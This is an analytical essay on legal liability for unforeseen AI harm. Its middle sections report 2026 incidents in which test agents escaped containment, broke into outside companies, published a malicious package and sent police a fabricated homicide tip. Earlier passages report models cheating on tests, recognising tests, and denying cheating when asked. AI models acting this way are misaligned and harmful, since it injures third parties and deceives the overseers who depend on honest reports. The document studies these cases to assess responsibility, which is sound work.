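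A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, so the developer may release it with misleadingly good test results. The simulated conversations largely avoided this problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of them as tests. Simulation is harder for agents, which act on files and websites that keep changing. Williams and colleagues gave another model the original code and records of earlier results, and had it imitate the results of the agents' actions. A model trying to tell the simulated runs from the real ones then did no better than chance.

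The measured rate of cheating also depends on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, checked the work of 22 models on hacking exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that had passed. One earlier audit had found it in 0.3% of records, and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted slightly different things, but the gap is wide enough that a developer cannot rely on a single low rate. Increasingly stern warnings not to cheat reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though for four models a warning made cheating more common.

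Asking the model what it did is also an unreliable check. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of five leading models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Reading a model's written reasoning helps more, but Thaman found an explicit justification for the cheat in only 72% of cases.

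A model that behaves well on test tasks may not behave well on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that some models almost never cheated on standard tasks but cheated more on difficult versions of them. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. This is worrying for developers, because customers are likely to give agents the jobs they find hard themselves. Forecasts based on old conversations have a similar weakness, because those conversations contain no examples of how people will use a tool that does not exist yet.

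Rare failures are the hardest to find. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model gives lethal advice once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including a single case, but a service that handles a billion would produce about 100. The developer could test carefully and still see no sign of the problem. It could find such failures more easily by focusing on conversations where they are more likely, such as those about medicines, but only if somebody already suspected that kind of failure.

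Only some of these gaps help a developer in court. A company that knows its model can recognise when it is being tested, or that its tests leave out difficult tasks, has reason to release the model more cautiously and monitor it afterwards. It can more credibly claim ignorance of a failure that was too rare for any practical test to find.

### Which outputs are really unanticipated

The experiments strongly support the claim that nobody can predict the exact output. None of these methods could have predicted which run would contain a cheat or what name a chatbot would give an invented case. The calculation by Restrepo and colleagues comes closest, but it works only for a model they made up.

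People also can't predict in detail how an agent will pursue a goal, but they know a good deal about how agents behave in general. The American standards agency NIST writes that researchers "have long known" that AI systems find and exploit loopholes in their tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes cheat even while their written reasoning refers to instructions not to. A developer therefore has good reason to expect an agent to take shortcuts, though it may not anticipate a particular one, such as gaining access to another company's computers.

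Models can have capabilities and tendencies that nobody knows about, but these tend to be discovered soon. Emergent misalignment surprised specialists in 2025, and OpenAI had no category for calculator hacking before GPT-5.1. Researchers could have found both with fairly ordinary tests, and once the results were published, other developers could test for the same behaviour. The defence that nobody knew what the model could do is therefore strongest for the first developer to encounter a new tendency, provided it had tested properly.

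There is much less evidence of entirely unknown kinds of harm. The failures in these studies are false statements, bad advice, deleted files and cheating, all of which people had worried about long before. Most of them would count as foreseeable at the level of description usually used in tort cases.

The evidence on this point is weaker than it looks, however, because researchers mostly count kinds of fault they already know about. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none, but the search was designed to detect only behaviour occurring at least three times in 100,000. It also covered only what the model wrote and did in ChatGPT, so it could miss a problem that shows only in the effects of those outputs. In Calo's garage example, every command the software gave might have looked normal, and only the exhaust in the house would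 have revealed the new behaviour.

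## The 2026 reports of AI agents breaking into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's computers while trying to cheat on a test. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google reported break-ins by their own agents. Developers already knew that agents take shortcuts, so a court would ask whether they could have expected shortcuts of this kind.

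### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done this.

OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The company wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It described the test environment as "highly isolated". Agents could install software through an internal service but should have had no other route to the internet.

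The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on these. They got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the internal service, then searched for the answers at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and got some private data and credentials. Most of these agents already had the correct answer. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

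OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening:

- 26 May: an agent in training reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw such access in late May, and also saw an agent using the internal service as a message board.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
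- 4 July: the agents' activity crashed the internal service. Security staff rebuilt it by 8 July, and agents were back online the same day.
- 10 to 12 July: the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: another alert led OpenAI to stop the runs. Its staff connected them with Hugging Face the next day.

The alert that ended the tests came 54 days after the first unauthorised access. In July OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". In late August it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and that the leaders who dealt with the July crash had not known about the message board.

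OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though the version available in July might have done worse. Even so, this is strong evidence of carelessness under Learned Hand's comparison, because OpenAI had already built the precaution and only had to switch it on. It could have monitored the agents even if measuring their hacking skill required turning off their refusals.

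### The break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that six of 141,006 test runs had ended in real break-ins, at three organisations. The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the exercises.

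In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and obtained several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

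Anthropic found these incidents on 24 July, though the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic first described the failure as mainly operational, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of a simulation.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It had found a fourth break-in that its first search missed, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. It had also rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier models, but its testing "did not anticipate" these incidents. It had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the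 targets were real and could not be solved within the permitted bounds.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, which an ordinary test could easily miss. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. If the simulation is representative, the break-ins were rare mainly because the situation was rare. Even at the 30% rate, ten simulated runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. That test would have been easy to run, so the dispute in court would be over whether a reasonable developer would have thought of it. Checking whether a made-up target has the same name as a real company is a more obvious precaution.

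Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation during testing. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* describes this as the third such case in recent weeks. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed the model's internet access on a mistake by its evaluation partner.

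Google's incidents happened in May, also in a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the fictional target again shared a real company's name. Gemini entered three companies' systems before it stopped, guessing passwords in one case and using exposed credentials in the other two. Irregular says it told all the developers involved in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the companies suffered no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Anthropic's first explanation was also fairly reassuring.

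Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in this case, but the testers had deliberately given it access, so a missing barrier was not the cause.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious cases, in which Claude had misused real websites during tests and internal work. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), says that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

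Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On 18 July, the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip through the police form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

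The tip went into spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

In other cases, Claude ran commands on a university's server after failing to reach a tool there, and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

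### What the developers knew beforehand

Some warnings were public. ExploitGym came with a paper, published on 11 May, whose title asks whether AI agents can turn security flaws into real attacks, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's researchers had already found that leading models would take harmful actions in simulations involving blackmail and corporate espionage.

| Incident | Earlier test results | Published warnings | Containment | What was a surprise |
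|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | UK tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, showed that it could sustain long hacking operations; OpenAI's staff had seen agents get online | ExploitGym paper; long record of agents cheating on tasks | One internal service, from which agents had already escaped | The particular flaws, the teamwork and the victim |
| Claude at four sets of targets, January and from April | Milder recklessness in some models | Research on harmful agents; some of Anthropic's own model reports | Open by mistake; staff thought it was closed | The open connection and the victims |
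| Gemini at three companies, May | Hacking skill was what the exercise measured | Research on agents that take shortcuts | Open by mistake | The open connection and the victims |
| Meta's model, disclosed in August | Similar to Gemini's, as far as Meta's account goes | Research on agents that take shortcuts | Open by mistake | Mainly the open connection and the victim |
| False police tip, July | Known tendency to keep going when blocked | Anthropic's own list of prohibited actions | None, since the task used live websites | The form and the victim |

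Anthropic's examples of milder recklessness come from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than the model involved in the January break-in. These examples are therefore weak evidence of what the company knew at the time.

None of the incidents in these rows involved an entirely unexpected kind of behaviour. In the capture-the-flag cases, the models were assigned to break into computers and broke into the wrong ones. OpenAI has the best argument that the route was unexpected, because nobody knew about the flaws its agents used in July. But its staff had already seen agents get out by another route in May, and after *Hughes v Lord Advocate* a defendant gains little by showing that only the route was unexpected.

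An unexpected victim could help a defendant more, since Cardozo denied Helen Palsgraf compensation because she was not a foreseeable victim. Hugging Face is a fairly predictable victim, because an agent looking for the answers to an AI test would naturally try a site where researchers publish such tests. The security company that ran Mythos 5's package is closer to Palsgraf, because the model had not targeted it and had no information that it existed. Still, anyone who publishes malicious software on a public registry can expect strangers to install it.

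The police tip is the case where foreseeability is clearest. Whoever wrote the list of prohibited actions was plainly thinking about what an agent might do to strangers' websites, but left out one of the most common ways to affect one. A claimant would have difficulty proving damage, because the tip harmed nobody.

### How much notice each disclosure gave

The incidents did not happen in the order in which the companies announced them, so a developer that disclosed later did not necessarily have less excuse. Claude broke into its first target in January, Gemini broke into three in May, and the false tip reached the police three days before OpenAI made the first announcement. These developers could not have learned from OpenAI's disclosure, because it came after their own incidents. OpenAI had arguably received the most specific warning, because its own staff had watched agents escape.

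In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), Ryan Calo says that OpenAI could point to the lack of any legal precedent, but defendants in incidents after 21 July could not. He says that showing that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

Anthropic's response is a useful standard for other developers. The company began its review within two days of OpenAI's announcement and stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review began. A developer that ran similar tests in August without checking their internet access would find it hard to defend its conduct as reasonable.

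The disclosures also suggest different precautions. OpenAI's disclosure suggests monitoring agents during tests, even in an environment that seems sealed. Anthropic's July report suggests verifying that the environment is sealed and telling the model which systems it may attack. The police tip suggests that a list of prohibited actions will leave something out, so listing what an agent may do is safer. These disclosures would have given developers little warning of a very different harm, such as an agent damaging machinery.

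A developer can also have notice of an incident through its own records without knowing that the incident happened. Anthropic had a transcript of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone found the break-in in it. A company that records everything its agents do but hardly reads the records cannot easily claim that it didn't know. In its defence, Anthropic had an enormous amount to read. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and it needed Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out.

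Jurors may hold companies liable more readily than the law strictly allows. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and advises them to document their risk controls. A record made before an incident would help an honest defendant counter the jurors' hindsight.

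### The limits of company-written reports

Nobody outside these companies can tell from their reports how many incidents there were. Anthropic's first search missed one incident, and the public learned about Google's from a newspaper. In late July OpenAI described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts. California's attorney general alleges that the company has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public can't check whether the two counts cover the same things.

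The reports are also poor evidence of who knew what. OpenAI says that different teams noticed the message board in May and handled the crash in July. That may well be true, but only emails and testimony could establish whether anyone passed the warning on or decided to ignore it. The accounts even differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI credits its own security alert, while the attorney general's complaint states that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

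METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's incident in August, and METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incident. The OpenAI investigation concerned why the models behaved as they did, which is a separate question from whether managers took reasonable care.

OpenAI's admission that it should have responded earlier deserves more weight than its description of the test environment as highly isolated, because a company's statement is most believable when it hurts the company. American courts usually admit a defendant's own statements about what it missed, though they generally do not let a claimant use the defendant's later repairs to prove negligence.

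### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for now. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. The claim rests on California's computer crime statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused its agents to do so, took data and introduced harmful code. It also cites state law barring the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

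A claim under this statute avoids the usual rule against negligence suits over purely financial loss, but the statute gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computers. LASST was neither, so it needs some other basis for suing. It must also prove knowledge. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The sightings in May show that somebody at OpenAI knew agents were getting online without permission, but not that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face. The bar on the autonomy defence does not prove that knowledge either.

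The latest legal step is a second suit, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against the same companies on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It accuses OpenAI of endangering the public, misleading people about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state seeks an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation, and that the complaint puts the number of agents in the July incident at about 700.

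The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The same complaint states that the models "do not behave predictably". These statements are compatible, though OpenAI's lawyers may argue otherwise, because a danger can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict the particular event. The two sides differ over how specifically to describe what happened. The state describes a dangerous model in a flawed test environment, while OpenAI's word "unprecedented" fits the particular chain of events. Courts generally use the broader description in tort cases, which gives the state the better argument. The state's claim that OpenAI misled people does not depend on foreseeability, only on whether what the company told the public was true.

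*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Companies give investors such warnings partly to protect themselves from claims that they hid a risk. But the warning could weaken a company's defense if someone injured by its agents sues, because the company would struggle to claim it had never considered that its agents may make it liable.

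### Whether design choices amount to criminal intent

No prosecutor has publicly charged any of these companies. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, explains why lawyers expect a very high burden of proof. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, sees no sign that the companies told their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thinks that even if an agent acted intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau would pursue people who create models to commit crimes.

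Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department could act against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Recklessness is easier to prove than intent, but it may not be enough, because the federal statute punishes reckless damage only by someone who intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. Calo also says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as going ahead despite being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. That is closer to what criminal lawyers normally call knowledge.

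The programmer mortoray (2026) argues in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* that the companies intended the break-ins. They choose a model's training data, decide which answers to reward, and give it tools and internet access. They also advertise models for security work, which includes finding ways to break into systems. On this view, emergent behaviour is a poor excuse, because a model's output is imprecise but "not wholly unpredictable". The essay adds that intent carries over from one target to another, so someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in a different one has still committed the crime.

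The argument about targets fails in most of these cases. Intent carries over from the intended target to the actual one when the original plan was a crime, as when a gunman aims at one person and hits another. Attacking a fictional company on a test machine is lawful, so there was no criminal intent to carry over. The companies meant to build models that can hack, but that doesn't mean they intended the break-ins, just as a locksmith who teaches an apprentice to open locks doesn't intend a burglary. If an output is only "not wholly unpredictable", that is a reason to call it foreseeable, which supports a negligence claim but falls well short of intent.

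The argument is stronger if a company keeps running its agents after it knows they are escaping. If OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a prosecutor could say that by the later tests another escape was practically certain. But courts have been reluctant to treat this sort of statistical certainty as criminal knowledge. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will eventually fall from one, but nobody charges it with killing him if it has taken proper precautions. A prosecutor would have a better case if somebody at the company knew that a particular group of agents was inside another company's systems and let them continue.

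## Experiments on how people assign credit, blame and foreseeability

A jury in the stove case would already know that the house caught fire when it decided what the developer could have foreseen. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two mistakes the jurors might make. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. In 1931 a New Jersey court penalised the executors of an estate for failing to sell its shares before the crash of 1929, which the court described as "almost sure to occur".

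### A flood precaution judged before and after the flood

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) measured hindsight bias in 76 Stanford undergraduates, using a scenario adapted from the Buffalo River flood case. Each student watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge before ice or debris dammed the river. A flood would cost $1 million. Learned Hand's test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%.

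Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and six (24%) chose to hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost the same evidence as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city knew when it decided. Even so, 29 (57%) held the city liable.

The judge also warned about half of the trial group that hindsight is always 20/20, and asked them to think of other ways events might have turned out. The warning made little difference, as 56% of the students who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

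Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the students in the planning committee may have been the ones who were wrong, since people can underestimate a danger that has not yet happened. But the evidence in the recording mostly supports the committee. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, later found the same effect in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In their main scenario, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection money on new kitchens for her workers. In one version the river stays low, and in the other it floods and kills a worker and his two children. In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent and more to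 blame. The differences were 0.66, 0.61 and 0.70 standard deviations, respectively. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

When 84 other people read both versions side by side, the gap in likelihood almost vanished (0.03) and the gap in negligence fell to 0.26. About four in five rated the two farmers as equally negligent. When they can compare the cases, most people seem to agree that the outcome should not affect the judgment. This is the best evidence that the effect is a mistake rather than a different idea of negligence.

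Sometimes, though, it is reasonable to treat an outcome as evidence of how likely it was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no systematic way of doing this. Suppose engineers think it equally probable that an agent lights the stove on one night in 1,000 or on one night in a million. If it lights the stove on its first night, the higher rate becomes 1,000 times as probable as the lower one. The fire is therefore evidence that the danger was real, but the resident must still show that the developer could have discovered it beforehand.

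### Judges and the level of description

Legal training does not remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case, either with or without its outcome. The judges who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and were more likely to find the defendant negligent.

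However, knowing the outcome made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable. This could matter in AI cases that depend on how broadly the harm is described, because hindsight may affect judgments less when the description is broad. Oeberst and Goeckenjan are cautious about this result because judges who knew the outcome were probably thinking of it when they answered the general question, while the others had to guess what "harm" meant. A sample of 84 could also be too small to detect a modest effect.

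*The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson et al., 1997) also found hindsight bias among 157 American state judges who assessed the work of auditors. One of the two remedies tested made the judges' evaluations significantly more favourable.

### Methods that reduce hindsight bias

Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, argues that warnings like the one in the Duluth experiment fail because they come after people have heard the story. He recruited 132 people online and gave each a short case about either a prank that caused a heart attack or a political rally that led to two killings. Before reading the case, half read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the rest.

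The drop is large, but everyone in the experiment knew the outcome before making an estimate, so it is unclear whether the warning corrected the bias or just led people to give lower numbers. If it just lowered the numbers, it could also make jurors underestimate a risk that was obvious all along.

Kneer and Skoczen tested three ways to reduce the effect of knowing the outcome on people's judgments. Asking people to estimate the danger before they learned the outcome helped only a little. Showing them both possible endings before saying which one happened worked better, cutting the gap in negligence ratings between the two outcomes from 0.60 to 0.12. An expert witness who put the chance of a flood at 5% most reliably corrected people's estimates of likelihood. Given that figure, people rated the flood nearly as likely whether or not it had happened, and the remaining gap in negligence ratings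 was no longer statistically significant.

An AI developer could give a jury this kind of figure if it had made a dated forecast before release, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. Nobody contradicted the expert in the experiment, but in a real trial the injured person would usually call an expert with a higher figure. A developer would also have no forecast for a kind of failure it never thought of, and it most needs protection from hindsight in those cases.

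If courts do not correct hindsight bias, defendants may try to protect themselves in advance. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) use a theoretical model to show that auditors who expect biased judges are likely to take excessive care. Capping damages or holding auditors liable only for gross negligence generally does not solve the problem. AI developers might likewise over-test their products or delay useful ones, though people who think developers currently test too little may not object to the extra caution.

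### Less credit for AI-assisted work, but as much blame

Hindsight can hurt inventors as well as defendants, because an invention can be patented only if it wasn't obvious when it was made. Conklin cites a 2006 study by Gregory Mandel in which hindsight affected mock jurors' judgments of obviousness. People who use AI may lose credit for another reason. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that a person earns credit through effort, talent or sacrifice, but can deserve blame just for being careless. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text after a few seconds' work may therefore deserve little praise if it is good but full blame if it is harmful.

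In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore about a character called Robin, who skims a blog post before publishing it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's own past writing. The post turns out to be either useful or full of harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

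The table compares using the standard model with writing the post by hand. It omits Singapore because a programming error spoiled the handwritten versions there. Effect sizes, in standard deviations, are in brackets.

| Country | Credit for the useful post | Blame for the harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.7 points lower (0.96) | 5.5 points higher (0.33), not significant |
| Britain | 18.5 points lower (0.74) | 11.4 points higher (0.67) |
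| China | 11.8 points lower (0.59) | 3.1 points lower (0.20), not significant |

In all three countries, participants gave Robin less credit for work done with a standard model, but not significantly less blame. In Britain they gave Robin more blame, which the researchers had not predicted. The researchers caution against comparing credit directly with blame, because participants rated them on different scales. Comparisons within each column do not have this problem.

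The results for the personalised model show that ordinary people do not apply anything like patent law's conception test. Participants gave Robin about as much credit for this model's post as for a handwritten one, even though Robin had no more idea of what the personalised model would write than of what the standard one would. Some explained that the post drew on Robin's earlier work.

The experiment was also more likely to show the asymmetry than many real cases would be, because Robin barely read the post before publishing it. That gave participants an obvious reason to blame Robin, whatever tool produced the post. They might judge a user who checked carefully and still missed the error quite differently.

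### Dividing blame between the machine, the user and the maker

Participants could blame only Robin. Other experiments also let people blame the machine, and the results depend on the comparison. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In a study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants blamed an automated system less than the human when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in the same situations. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which people never blamed property more than its owner, although it also notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than they blame human drivers for similar accidents.

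People seem to blame the person using an AI system less when the system has more autonomy. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 a story about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. In one version, the AI system only searched and organised documents. In another, it drafted the recommendation, and a human reviewer could revise it. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. Average ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the AI system's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The version people read accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings of the reviewer and 72% of the variation in ratings of the AI system.

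These effects are very large, but the stories changed several things at once. As the AI system did more, the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to intervene, and people may have excused the reviewer for that reason. Liu and Li also did not vary how predictable the system was. To test whether unpredictability itself reduces blame, researchers would need to compare two equally autonomous systems, one known to make this error and one that had never made it before.

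Nguyen and colleagues used a task closer to a jury's. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, taught them simplified legal tests of carelessness, causation and foreseeability, and had each divide the fault in two of four cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants could assign fault to the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the reading checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case.

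The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide it again. The manuscript case shows what could happen to the machine's share. Three participants had at first given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Their second answers differed:

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
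| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first moved the machine's whole share to the deployer, and the second divided it among the other three parties roughly in proportion to their original shares. The third gave the deployer less blame than before. Most American states reduce damages by the victim's share of the fault, so on a loss of $100,000 the victim would receive $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 under these answers.

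Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 of the usable answers. In 71 of those (73%), they moved some of its share to the victim, the user or both instead of the deployer after the new instruction. In 26 answers (27%), they gave the victim or user more than a proportional split would have. Some of this may be noise, because people often change such numbers slightly when asked again, and no control group answered twice without the new instruction.

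In a last round, the mock jurors learned how their percentages would affect the payment, including rules with thresholds at which a few points of fault could leave the victim with nothing from the case. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed one of these thresholds, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among people who had not learned the rules. Few people seem to change their view of the facts to get a victim paid. But each mock juror decided alone after reading a paragraph, while a real jury hears days of evidence and argues about it.

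### Whether the public would accept an output with no owner but someone liable

People gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model but did not reduce the blame, which suggests that many would find this arrangement natural. The personalised model is a partial exception, because people might want Robin to own its output even where the law would not allow it. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) makes the untested prediction that users who feel they had little influence over a work will also feel less answerable for it. If so, a user may find the arrangement less fair than an onlooker does.

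People agree less about who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. One of the mock jurors wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Other jurors passed part of the machine's share to the victim.

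None of these experiments tested the hardest case, in which everyone was careful and nobody could have foreseen the harm. Results from such a test would show what jurors are inclined to do, which would help a legislature predict how a rule would work in court, but they would not show that the rule is fair. In the Duluth trial, for example, most of the students were ready to make the city pay for a decision that most of the planning committee would also have made.

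## Proposed rules for who should bear unforeseen harm

A legislature or a higher court can tell jurors which rule to apply, whatever the jurors are inclined to do. Scholars and campaigners have proposed several rules for harm that nobody expected. The fire that the household agent started while the resident slept is a convenient test of each rule, because we can ask who would pay for the burns, what the resident would have to prove, and what defense the developer could raise.

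### Presuming that AI behaviour is unpredictable

Developers usually plead unpredictability as an excuse. Rane, a researcher at Princeton, would make it the starting point of the case against them. Courts would presume that an AI system behaves less predictably than a person, and that nobody should use one where its decisions could seriously hurt people. Once the resident showed that the agent had caused the fire, the developer would have to rebut these presumptions with evidence such as:

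- a published analysis of how the model behaves, including how it fails with ordinary users;
- independent tests on a representative sample of the model's real uses;
- data and code that let outsiders check those tests, in confidence if necessary;
- a review before anyone put the model to a use for which nobody had tested it.

A developer with this evidence would be better protected, though not immune, and a developer without it would be "fully exposed".

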